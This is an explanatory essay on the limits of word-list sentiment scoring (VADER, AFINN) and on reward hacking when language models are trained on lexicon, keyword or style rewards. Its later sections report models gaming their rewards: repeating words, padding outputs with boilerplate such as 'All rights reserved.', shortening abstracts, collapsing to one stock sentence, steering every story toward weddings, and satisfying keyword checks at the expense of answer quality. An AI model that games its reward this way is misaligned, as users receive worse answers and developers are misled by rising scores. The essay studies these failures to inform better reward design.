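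Neural networks that read whole sentences can also get negation wrong. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tests pairs of prompts, one plain and one negated, where the negation changes which of two answers is correct. All the models did significantly worse on the negated prompts. The negation did shift their internal preferences between the two answers, but often not far enough to change the answer they gave. Disabling certain components that seemed to act as shortcuts raised accuracy on negated prompts. A bare word table would fail this kind of test completely, because adding "not" doesn't change its score.

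The wording of a negation also affects these models' accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports dramatically different accuracy on questions that mean the same thing but express negation with a prefix such as "un-" or with the separate word "not". The paper also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation. Replacing a table with a language model therefore makes negation errors less systematic but doesn't eliminate them.

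### Irony

The sarcastic complaint "Great, another three hours at the gate. Best airline ever" gets 6.3 points from the VADER entries for "great" (3.1) and "best" (3.2), more than three times the score of a sincere "The staff were good". The error is large because sarcastic writers tend to choose strong praise. A program can search for the "not" in "not good", but nothing in the wording of this complaint marks the praise as insincere. To recognize the sarcasm, a reader has to know that people dislike waiting at airports.

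VADER's rules for emphasis increase the error on sarcastic text because they strengthen a word's literal sentiment. Someone who writes "GREAT, another three hours at the gate. Best airline EVER!!!" is probably angrier than someone who writes it without the emphasis, but the capitals add 0.73 points and the exclamation marks 0.88, so the score rises to 7.9.

The code contains one entry aimed at sarcasm, the phrase "yeah right", with a score of −2, but it rarely applies. The program looks for such phrases only near a scored word that has at least three words before it, and the match is case-sensitive, so a reply that opens with "Yeah right" gets no correction.

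Riloff, Qadir and colleagues (2013), in *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation*, studied a common form of sarcastic tweet in which something unpleasant follows a positive expression, such as "I love being ignored". Their program started with the word "love" and tweets that their writers had labelled as sarcastic. It collected phrases for unpleasant situations that often followed "love" in those tweets, used them to find more positive phrases, and repeated the two steps. The phrases helped a classifier find sarcastic tweets that it otherwise missed.

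Their result suggests that to recognize even this one type of sarcasm, a word table would have to list situations as well as words, and "three hours at the gate" is one of a practically endless number. It would also need a rule that scores a positive word differently when it appears next to an unpleasant situation. Adding up scores can't do this. If a designer gave the wait a score of −3, the complaint would still have a positive total of 3.3.

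NLTK's test sentences include a milder form of irony, in a complaint spread over three lines. In it, customers "fall in love" with something that later stops working, often just as its warranty ends. VADER scores the first line 0.64 and the other two zero. The bare lookup gives the whole complaint +3.2, all from "love".

### Domain and word sense

The same word can be praise on one subject and neutral or critical on another. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, applied the negative word list from the Harvard dictionary, which psychologists had developed, to the annual reports of American companies. Almost three quarters of the words it counted as negative, such as "tax", "cost" and "liability", are not usually negative in finance. A report that mentioned tax often would score as more negative whatever the company's results. VADER took some of its candidate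 words from the General Inquirer, which includes the Harvard dictionary, and its context-free ratings are open to the same error.

Word scores can also be wrong for food writing. AFINN, an older word list with scores from −5 to +5, gives "bold" +2 and "bitter" −2, but a dark chocolate maker who uses both words in one sentence means both as praise.

Films, the subject of the VADER experiments, have their own vocabulary. *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada et al.) describes a classifier that learned from 2,000 film reviews and judged 85.1 per cent of them correctly. Many of its strongest signals were words that a lexicon would also score as negative, such as "worst" and "waste", or positive, such as "memorable" and "wonderful". Others were specific to films and hard to explain, including mentions of the writer. Such signals may help classify existing reviews, but a reward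 built from them would train a model to mention or avoid the writer, which would not improve its text.

Words with more than one sense pose a narrower version of the same problem. Hutto and Gilbert compare a contract in which "there's a catch" with a fisherman who sells his catch. A table has only one score for "catch", which can't be right in both cases. Common words cause more trouble than rare ones. VADER scores "like" at 1.5, so "It looked like rain" counts as a positive sentence. The NLTK code includes an exception to keep the "kind" in "kind of good" from counting as positive, but the bare lookup does not.

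Labelling each word's part of speech before the lookup would separate some of these senses, such as "like" as a verb and "like" as a preposition. It would not help with "catch", which is a noun in both of Hutto and Gilbert's sentences.

### Quotation and stories

A text can contain praise that its author doesn't share. For example, "The poster called it the best film of the year. It was not." scores 3.2. VADER's negation rule doesn't change the score because it only covers words before "best". Working out whose opinion a word expresses usually requires reading beyond its sentence, and sometimes beyond its paragraph.

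Plot summaries, which are common in film reviews, cause a related problem. A reviewer who writes that a thriller has "great bad guys" is praising it, but "bad" takes 2.5 points off the 3.1 for "great". Reviews of horror and war films should lose more points this way than reviews of romantic comedies, because their summaries have to mention violent or frightening events.

Word scores can also understate how bad an event is when a text describes it in plain words. Among NLTK's test sentences, "the twin towers collapsed today" scores −0.27, which is less negative than the −0.36 for "Today sux".

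*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) tested this more systematically, with 480 short texts designed for research on how language models represent emotion. In 192 of them, a situation evokes one of eight emotions without naming it. In one story, a man finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawals. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. Another 192 texts are neutral versions with the same characters and setting. In the neutral version of this story, the fund has grown by four percent and the brother's signature is from opening the account. The remaining 96 are less intense stories and vivid descriptions without emotion, such as a lathe cutting brass.

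VADER gave the emotional stories lower scores than the neutral ones, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. But none of the strongly scored words in the emotional stories named an emotion. The most frequent were "hand" (40 times), "block", "clean", "like", "clear" and "wrong", while "death" and "died" appeared eight times each. The descriptions without emotion also scored differently from the neutral stories, because technical words such as "error" and "block" have scores.

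Sorting the stories by emotion shows how misleading this is.

| Emotion the story evokes | Median VADER score |
|---|---|
| Amazement | −0.450 |
| Vigilance | −0.226 |
| Admiration | −0.190 |
| Rage | 0.044 |
| Grief | 0.058 |
| Loathing | 0.070 |

A reward based on these scores would be higher for a typical story of rage than for one of admiration, probably because people show admirable qualities in bad situations. A story about a nurse who stays with a dying patient needs words with negative scores, while a story of rage about a theft within a family can be told in neutral words about bank statements.

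The test is harder for VADER than ordinary text would be, because Keeman used VADER's scores to find emotional adjectives that other checks had missed and rewrote the stories that contained them. Most writers use emotion words, which a lexicon picks up. One psychologist also wrote all the stories, so the pattern may partly reflect a personal style.

Keeman ran the same texts through a neural classifier trained to recognize seven emotions, with mixed results. Based on the published statistics, the classifier would rate a randomly picked emotional story as more emotional than a randomly picked neutral one 73 per cent of the time. VADER would give the emotional story the lower score 69 per cent of the time. This separates the two kinds of story nearly as well, but a lower score is wrong for about half the emotions.

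The classifier identified the correct emotion in only 5.2 per cent of the stories, below the 14.3 per cent expected from guessing, and mostly predicted disgust. On a set of texts that do contain emotion words, it was right 82.5 per cent of the time. So this network, too, seems to have depended heavily on emotion words, even though it processes them in context. Larger language models probably capture emotional information beyond these words. In earlier experiments by Keeman, simple probes on the internal activity of Llama and Gemma models separated emotional from neutral stories perfectly, and were only 1 to 7 per cent less accurate at identifying the specific emotion than when emotion words were present.

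### Dialect and identity

VADER's raters took a reading test and earned a bonus for agreement, which reduces careless answers. These measures also mean that where communities use a word differently, the table records the more common use.

In African American English and several other dialects, a second negative word also reinforces the first, so "The food ain't never good" is a firm complaint. VADER multiplies the 1.9 for "good" by −0.74 for "never" and again by −0.74 for "ain't", which gives +1.04. It correctly scores "The food isn't good" at −1.41, so the same complaint can score as positive or negative depending on the speaker's dialect.

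AFINN handles British slang badly. It scores "bloody" at −3 and "brilliant" at 4, so "bloody brilliant" totals 1, a quarter of the score for "brilliant" alone, even though the phrase is the stronger compliment.

Hutto and colleagues added special cases by hand for some slang, including a vulgar American phrase of praise that is one word longer than an insult. The fix works in NLTK's examples, where the praise scores 0.61 and the insult −0.56. But the code lists only seven such phrases, and a comment in it mentions others, such as "under the weather", as future work.

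If a table gives a negative score to a word that names a group of people, every mention lowers the text's score, whether the text insults the group, defends it or quotes a member describing their own life. Raters who estimate what "most other people" would answer may also report a prejudice they don't hold. A designer can at least remove the penalty by reading through the table and setting those entries to zero.

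Accuracy can depend on the writer's group even when the text contains no group words or dialect grammar. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) tested VADER, LIWC and the NRC emotion lexicon alongside trained classifiers and nine language models, and found that automatic tools miss more of the emotion in men's writing. Replacing word lists with neural networks therefore does not guarantee equal accuracy across groups of writers. The gap could arise because men express emotion with fewer of the words people expect, which is the situation Keeman's stories imitate.

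### Lexicons compared with classifiers and language models

VADER was a strong competitor when Hutto and Gilbert published it in 2014. On tweets it scored 0.96 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Individual human raters scored 0.84. Hutto and Gilbert also trained several classifiers on half of each of four collections (tweets, film reviews, product reviews and newspaper opinion pieces). On three of the four, VADER did at least as well as the classifiers trained on the same kind of text.

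These classifiers were simple by current standards, but newer ones don't always do better. *The Dark Side of AI Transformers* (2026) compared VADER with BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, four neural networks that read words in context. The networks tended to label neutral texts as positive or negative, and DistilBERT's F1, averaged over the three classes, was about the same as VADER's. A lexicon has an advantage with neutral text because it gives a sentence without scored words exactly zero.

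Comparisons also depend on where researchers set the cutoff between neutral and positive. The 2026 study of men's and women's writing counts a final VADER score of 0.05 or more as positive. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025) counts everything between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. A text whose word scores add up to 0.3 has a final score of about 0.08, so it is positive in the first study and neutral in the second. Few single words have scores that close to zero, but praise and criticism nearly cancel in many texts.

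Lexicons remain useful for measuring averages over many texts. Suppose a word table correctly labels 70 per cent of favorable reviews and 70 per cent of unfavorable ones. If 80 per cent of one hotel's reviews are favorable and 60 per cent of another's, the table will label about 62 and 54 per cent as favorable. Both figures are wrong, but with a thousand reviews for each hotel, the one with the higher share of favorable reviews will almost certainly still score higher. The table is less reliable for comparing a single favorable review with a single unfavorable one. It labels both correctly only 49 per cent of the time, gives them the same label 42 per cent of the time, and ranks them in the wrong order the other 9 per cent.

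The average is only reliable if errors are about equally common in both groups. If guests at one hotel are more sarcastic, its average shifts, and more reviews won't correct it. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) found this kind of error in research on rhetorical stance, such as how certain writers sound. The study labelled an entire collection of texts with both a keyword lexicon and a large language model, and found that the lexicon's measurements were systematically off. This treats the language model's labels as the standard, and those can be wrong too, but a larger collection would not have averaged the difference away.

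Training on a word-level reward relies on the comparisons that a lexicon handles worst. The update compares completions of the same opening, so they usually share a subject, and errors due to domain partly cancel. The completions differ mainly in small details of wording. Suppose the model completes "The acting was" in four ways.

| Completion | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 1.9 | 2.15 |
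| okay | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| never boring | −1.3 | −1.05 |
| not bad | −2.5 | −2.25 |

The only complaint among the four gets the largest advantage, so the update makes the model more likely to produce it. This mistake might matter little in a survey of a million reviews, because the reviewers don't see the scores. But training shifts a model toward sentences that score well, so the share of misread sentences in its output can grow.

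## How models exploit word-level rewards

Suppose a word table scores 999 of every 1,000 texts from the reference model sensibly and gives the remaining one far too much. Anyone who checked the table on ordinary text would find an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Training changes that rate, because the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each text's probability by an exponential of its reward. If a share $\varepsilon$ of texts earns $\Delta$ points more than the others, which all earn about the same, that share grows at the optimum to

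$$\frac{\varepsilon\, e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\, e^{\Delta/\beta}}.$$

| Extra reward for the misread texts | Their share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.1% |
| 1 point | 0.7% |
| 2 points | 5% |
| 4 points | 75% |
| 6 points | 99% |

In the VADER experiments, where each "great" contributed 0.62 points, four extra points would take six or seven uses of the word.

Training can reinforce a text that the reward wrongly gives a high score only after the model has sampled it. With batches of 64, a text with a one-in-1,000 chance of being sampled appears about once every 16 batches, and it then receives a large advantage. If the reward is a sum of word scores, the model can also reach much rarer exploits in steps. For example, each superfluous "great" in a review raises its score.

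Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, warn that learned rewards have the same problem. A scorer can do well on data like that used to build it, while training amplifies the few patterns it overrates. They trace these errors to noise in human judgments, accidental correlations in real text, and generated texts that differ from anything the scorer was built on. All three problems also affect word tables. Ten ratings per word leave some noise in each score, film reviews that mention the writer happen to be more or less favorable than others, and nobody rated the word "great" repeated seventeen times in a row.

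### The formal definition applied to a word table

The reversals that make a proxy hackable, in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, have a simple formula. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. A reversal is any two available policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

For an unclipped word table, the proxy side is simple:

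$$J_2(\pi) = \sum_w V(w)\, n_\pi(w),$$

where $n_\pi(w)$ is the average number of times the policy writes the word $w$ in a text. Two policies with the same average counts get the same score, however different their texts are. So let $\pi'$ write good reviews, and let $\pi$ write the same reviews with the words shuffled and one "great" added. The shuffled reviews score 3.1 VADER points higher, and readers prefer the originals. This works for any table with at least one positive entry.

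Policies that choose at random make reversals far more common. Imagine three kinds of text, scored by a table and by readers.

| Text | Table | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, enthusiastic review | 8 | 10 |
| Short, sober recommendation | 2 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

The table and the readers rank the three texts in the same order, but they can disagree about a policy that mixes them. A policy that writes the enthusiastic review half the time and gibberish otherwise averages 4 on the table and 5 with readers. The sober recommendation gets 2 and 9, so the mixture scores higher on the table but lower with readers. Skalse and colleagues generalize this in part of their proof. If two rewards place a policy at different points between the best and the worst, some mixture of the best and worst will rank above that policy under one reward and below it under the other.

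Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if we consider only policies that already earn a high proxy reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

According to an earlier theorem, any finite set of policies, such as the saved checkpoints of one training run, has a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition that fails when there are only two policies. If readers prefer one of two checkpoints, a proxy that separates them must either match that preference or reverse it. With three checkpoints, a proxy can usually tie two and still rank the third correctly. The theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and there is no reason to expect a given word table to be one.

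Some reversals are also harmless in practice, such as those involving excellent texts that score badly, because training would be unlikely to find those texts anyway. Skalse and colleagues worry more about cases in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, leading developers to trust the proxy, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who optimized hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

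The VADER models may not have gone as far as wholesale repetition. Their average rewards correspond to only two to four uses of "great" per text, including the film-review opening.

### A required word

Khalifa and colleagues compared several methods of training the language model GPT-2 on the same rewards. In each of 17 experiments, a text received a reward of 1 if it met a fixed requirement and 0 otherwise. Nine experiments required a particular word, and four required any word from a topic list. The other four required a classifier to label the text positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait.

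With such a reward, it is easy to describe what training should produce. The ideal model writes only texts that meet the requirement, in the same proportions as GPT-2 writes them:

$$p(x) = \frac{a(x)\,b(x)}{Z},$$

where $a(x)$ is GPT-2's probability for the text, $b(x)$ is 1 if the text qualifies and 0 if not, and $Z$ is the share of GPT-2's texts that qualify. Each qualifying text becomes $1/Z$ times as likely, so the KL divergence from GPT-2 is $-\log Z$. If the published word frequencies are shares of texts, always including "US" takes a divergence of at least 5.0 nats and always including "amusing" at least 9.7.

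Any other model $\pi$ that always meets the requirement drifts further than this minimum:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,a) = -\log Z + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

The added term measures changes to the writing that do not help meet the requirement, and it is large for a model that always writes the same sentence.

Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four ways. REINFORCE, the simplest reward-based algorithm, maximizes the reward with no penalty for drifting from GPT-2. A variant gives each qualifying text a reward equal to its probability under GPT-2. The third method is PPO with the KL penalty of Ziegler and colleagues. The fourth is their own, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), which trains the model to match the ideal distribution instead of maximizing a score. It draws texts from a sampling model $q$ and weights each one in training in proportion to $a(x)b(x)/q(x)$. A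 qualifying text that the sampler already produces too often gets a small weight, whereas an ordinary reward gives every copy the full score.

On average across the 17 experiments, REINFORCE reached the maximum reward very early, but it moved extremely far from GPT-2 and its text lost most of its variety. PPO with the penalty earned slightly more reward than GDC, but its text was less diverse and its training was much less stable. GDC stayed closest to GPT-2 and produced the most diverse text overall, though some of its texts still failed the requirement when training stopped after 30,000 steps.

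Samples from the "very positive" experiment make the differences plain. Each of these counts as very positive.

| Method | Text | Copies in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance" | 1 |
| REINFORCE, rewarding probability | "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" | 10,000 |
| PPO with KL penalty | the same sentence about journalism | 4,418 |
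| PPO with KL penalty | "Be the first to know. No one covers what is happening" (cut here) | 3,560 |
| GDC | "This book is incredibly rich, entertaining, and extremely enjoyable" | 1 |

REINFORCE repeats words within a text, but its texts differ from one another. PPO writes fluent sentences but repeats them across texts, so two sentences account for 80 per cent of its output. Most earlier work relied on measuring variety within single texts, which would miss PPO's repetition entirely, so Khalifa and colleagues also measured how much the samples overlap with one another.

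The variant that rewards probability behaved as its objective would suggest, since a model earns the maximum by always writing the most probable qualifying text. PPO's collapse is more surprising, because its objective doesn't favor a single sentence. At the KL-penalized optimum, every qualifying text has its probability multiplied by the same factor, so their proportions should match GPT-2's. GPT-2 is very unlikely to have written the same sentence in almost half of its very positive texts, and GDC, which comes closer to GPT-2's proportions, shows no such repetition. The collapse seems to come more from the training process than from the objective.

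A plausible cause is that common sentences appear in more batches and so are reinforced more. The KL penalty counteracts this, but it grows only with the logarithm of how many times more often the policy writes a sentence than GPT-2 did. If GPT-2 wrote a sentence once in 1,000 texts and the policy now writes it 44 per cent of the time, the penalty for that sentence is 6.1β. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the sentence's reward after the penalty is still 0.39, which is higher than that of a typical text that doesn't qualify.

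These samples come from a classifier reward, not a word table, but 13 of the 17 experiments used words. Rewarding a word's presence has the same weakness because, as Khalifa and colleagues remark, a model can perfectly meet any fixed requirement by always writing the same suitable sentence.

### Plainer words and shorter sentences

Wang and colleagues got a useful result from word scores, but only by stopping training in time. They trained Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, to rewrite scientific abstracts in plainer language, starting from a version already fine-tuned on pairs of abstracts and significance statements. They kept the weight of the word-frequency score at 4 and varied the weight of the penalty for long sentences. For comparison, they trained another model on the Automated Readability Index, a standard formula that estimates a US school grade from the length of words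 and sentences.

| Reward | Sentence-length weight | Grade level | Words per sentence | Word-frequency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 15.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 |
| Readability formula | | 12.6 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| Word and sentence scores | 0.05 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 12.7 |
| Word and sentence scores | 0.08 | 13.7 | 20.2 | 12.5 |
| Word and sentence scores | 0.1 | 13.3 | 19.3 | 12.4 |
| Word and sentence scores | 0.2 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 12.4 |

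The best model lowered the grade level from 15.5 to 12.5, roughly from college to the end of high school. The original abstracts in the collection average 18.9. The model's score on an automatic comparison of meaning with the human-written statements stayed almost the same, at 0.64 before training and 0.63 after. The model trained on the formula reached nearly the same grade level, but mainly by shortening sentences. Its word-frequency score barely changed, while the best model's rose by 0.5, which means the best model's words became about 1.6 times as frequent on average.

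The readability formula did worse in pilot runs, where it was also the sole reward. The model often compressed the abstract too far, sometimes into a single sentence. Shortening is an obvious way to improve a readability score, because leaving out a difficult finding removes its difficult words and the formula doesn't measure completeness. The published model is an intermediate checkpoint, saved before training became seriously unstable.

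Models also began to exploit the combined reward by ending outputs with short phrases such as "All rights reserved." and "(show more)". Suppose a rewrite has five sentences of 20 words each. Adding "All rights reserved." creates a sixth sentence of three words and lowers the average sentence length from 20 to 17.2 words, without making the rest of the text any easier to read.

The sentence-length weight determines how much reward this trick adds. The drop of 2.8 words adds 0.57 points at a weight of 0.2 and 1.4 points at 0.5. Replacing difficult words throughout the text, as the best model did, adds only about 2 points. With β at 0.2, where Wang and colleagues started training, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of adding the phrase by 17 at the lower weight and by about 1,200 at the higher one. This estimate leaves out the phrase's effect on the word-frequency score, but it fits the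 result at a weight of 0.5, where the phrases appeared and training collapsed within a few hundred steps.

The KL penalty was active in these runs. Wang and colleagues had feared that without it the model might write "is is is", a very common word repeated, and they found no repetition when they read the outputs. The penalty offers less protection against "All rights reserved." because a model trained on many web pages probably assigns the phrase a fairly high probability at the end of an abstract. The starting model already produced a similar phrase, "(PsycINFO Database Record)", in some of its outputs, and further training spread it to others. The PPO run whose outputs thanked readers for supporting journalism had also settled on web boilerplate. The exploits that get past a KL penalty tend to be texts that are already plausible under the reference model.

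When training stopped mattered as much as the reward weights. On a separate set of abstracts, the measured reading level often leveled off during training and then began to fall rapidly again. At the same point, how common the words were began to vary much more between sentences of the same text. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was sacrificing quality and meaning for a better score, so they reported the last checkpoint before the change. Trailing phrases were accumulating once the standard deviation of the sentences' word scores passed about 0.6. Adding this standard deviation to the reward had limited success.

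The gain of three grade levels therefore comes from a model whose training someone monitored and stopped, and a run left to finish can't be expected to match it. The manual check covered only 5 per cent of the outputs, or ten abstracts per model. The annotators found no invented claims in those, but even if one output in five contained such a claim, a sample of ten would contain none about 11 per cent of the time. In less formal reading, the researchers did find simple, vague, invented statements in the outputs of over-trained checkpoints.

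### The wedding parties

The best-known story about a model trained for cheerfulness is an anecdote that the pseudonymous researcher janus heard from Paul Christiano. Janus retells it in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 LessWrong post, and introduces it as "something like this". While Christiano worked at OpenAI, the team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's continuation eventually described a wedding party.

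The story usually led to the wedding smoothly and coherently. In at least one case, however, the model ended the story it was given, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Christiano said that the team had tried only prompts from a collection of fiction and that, as far as he knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. The post includes no samples, reward curves or settings from the run, so readers cannot check how often the weddings occurred or how long the model had trained.

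The correction at the top of Janus's post concerns a different model, text-davinci-002, and doesn't affect the account of the wedding model. Janus had assumed that text-davinci-002 got its repetitive habits from reinforcement learning on human feedback, but later learned that OpenAI had used a different method. The post also cites a similar, better-documented case from an appendix to OpenAI's work on summarization. A model trained too hard on a learned reward wrote its summaries in one fixed template, with recurring misspellings such as "postponees".

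The reward for the wedding model was a neural network, so this example is not direct evidence about word tables. It is consistent with the network rating weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. Even a small difference is enough to push the model toward weddings when training is strong and the reward ignores how the story began. A word table could have a similar effect, because stories about weddings often use words like "love" and "happy", and the optimum raises the probability of whatever subjects lead to high-scoring words.

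Janus suggests that the section break may be an early form of power-seeking, since it frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. A simpler explanation is that a break is sometimes the way to reach a wedding with the smallest KL penalty. If a story is about a shipwreck, a believable transition to a wedding may take many improbable sentences, each of which adds to the penalty, whereas section breaks are common in fiction. This explanation fits janus's prediction that breaks would be more frequent when no short transition is available. Nobody has published a test of that prediction.

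### Keyword checks in newer models

More recent experiments measure the loss of quality directly. Users often add small requirements to a request, such as mentioning a word at least three times, and a short program can check them. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used such checks as rewards for an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model.

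| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword requirements met | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| Unfamiliar requirements about words met | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (an AI judge compares whole answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |

The model became much better at meeting requirements, including kinds it had never trained on, and its performance in mathematics barely dropped. But its score for whole answers fell by more than a third. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to prioritize the requirement over the task. For example, when asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, they tend to obey the rule at the expense of the recipe, whereas many other models write a recipe and break the rule.

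In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues repeated this kind of training with five model configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each of the 95,373 training prompts had one to five requirements, and the reward was the share of requirements met. On a separate benchmark, the average score for meeting requirements rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but the average quality of the answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

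Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a requirement can make a good answer harder to write. But quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model passed the check both before and after training and didn't need to change anything, compared with 2.05 points on prompts where it went from failing to passing. The difficulty of meeting the requirement therefore can't account for most of the loss.

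Compliance rose most and quality fell most for requirements about words, and answers also became much shorter. Across all types of requirement, the average answer from the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Yoon and colleagues also used the original model's probabilities to measure how natural Qwen3-1.7B's answers were as replies to the request alone. The geometric mean probability per token fell from about 22 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

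*Correlated Proxies* distinguishes reward hacking from an imperfect but useful reward by testing whether the trained model is worse than the one it started from. The five models here are worse, so they count as reward hacking. The checkpoint that Wang and colleagues published probably does not, since its texts became easier to read with little measurable loss of meaning.

A stronger KL penalty reduces the loss of quality but also removes most of the gain in meeting requirements. Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient β in steps from 0 to 0.05 for Qwen3-1.7B. At 0.05, quality was back to its original 3.98, but the score for meeting requirements rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. At the usual setting of 0.001, it rose to 41.44.

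Larger models show the same pattern. Three AI judges rated DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation 9.33 out of 10 when it answered one request without extra requirements. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passes the program's check but got 2.00 from the judges. Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of released OLMo 3 models, before and after training that included such checks. In every pair, the later model met more requirements but gave worse answers. That training covered other tasks too, so the checks may not be the only cause.

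### Which rewards allow which exploits

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking into four levels, from exploiting surface features of a text to tampering with the tests and logs that developers rely on. Most exploits of word scores belong to the first level, which the survey describes as the most common. At this level, a model produces more of a feature that correlates with high scores because that is easier than improving the text. Exploits within this level differ by how the reward is computed.

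| Exploit | Property of the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Every occurrence earns credit | "happy happy happy" under a summed table |
| Padding | Extra material costs nothing or improves an average | "All rights reserved." |
| Shortening | Missing content costs nothing | An abstract reduced to one sentence |
| One stock sentence | Each text is scored alone, with no credit for variety | Thanks for supporting journalism |
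| Praise regardless of the prompt | The score ignores what the user asked for | Wedding parties |

Repetition and padding can look alike, but different reward rules encourage them. A presence reward gives nothing for a second "great", so it doesn't encourage repetition. It may still encourage padding if the model can't predict which word will count.

In *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to name the emotions in videos exploited its reward by producing long lists. The reward compares the model's words with human labels and counts synonyms such as "glad" and "happy" as one emotion. Naming more emotions improved the chance of a match, and adding synonyms did no harm. The model scored 68.39 on the benchmark without a penalty for long lists, and between 67.60 and 68.05 with three different penalties, all of which prevented overlong answers. An advantage of less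 than one point was apparently enough to change the model's behavior.

Shorter answers have two causes, which need different remedies. When the reward is an average over words, a short text scores well if its few words do. A checklist reward doesn't use an average, but many requirements are easier to meet in a short answer. For example, a model that must use exactly five numbers has fewer chances to make a mistake if it writes nothing else.

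A model can earn high reward by repeating a stock sentence even when each text is scored correctly. "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" is positive, and a person might well give it full marks. The repetition is visible only across many outputs, so a reward that scores texts one at a time can't detect it. Similarly, an evaluator who sees a single text without its prompt can't tell whether the model would give praise regardless of the prompt. In Marks and colleagues' set-up, the overseer did score the film-review opening, but only by adding its words to the total, which doesn't test whether the continuation fits.

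Changing a reward to prevent one exploit can create another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques that match those of human reviewers. The first reward was recall, the share of the human points that the model also made, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. The researchers switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match human ones. Late in a long run, the model began to repeat identical critiques, presumably because each copy of a matching point counted as another match.

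The reversal was even sharper when Yoon and colleagues tried to stop Qwen3-1.7B from giving short, unnatural answers by adding a bonus for text to which the original model assigned a high probability as a reply to the request. Answers grew to 1,677 tokens, compared with the original model's 485, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71 per cent to 18, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Quality dropped to 1.91, below the 2.16 reached with the requirement checks alone.

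## Word preferences inside learned reward models

A learned reward model scores whole texts in context, so it can distinguish "good" from "not good", and it has no fixed word scores that a language model could accumulate. It can still give higher scores to texts that contain certain words. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins because of a reward meant to encourage a playful style.

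### How a style reward spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Nobody was especially alarmed, because the words were still rare.

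Mentions of "goblin" rose by more with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful, wise and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT's output. If the model had picked up the word from an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

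The prompt explained some of the model's mentions of goblins, but these had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favoring outputs with either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

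Comparing outputs for the same task matters because goblins come up more often in some tasks than in others. If fantasy stories earned higher rewards than tax advice, a comparison across all tasks would make "goblin" look valuable even if the word had no effect. OpenAI reports neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in reward. The smallest number of datasets that could yield 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 favoring goblins. With 21 datasets, if the words made no difference, a result at least that favorable to goblins would occur by chance in about one audit in 75.

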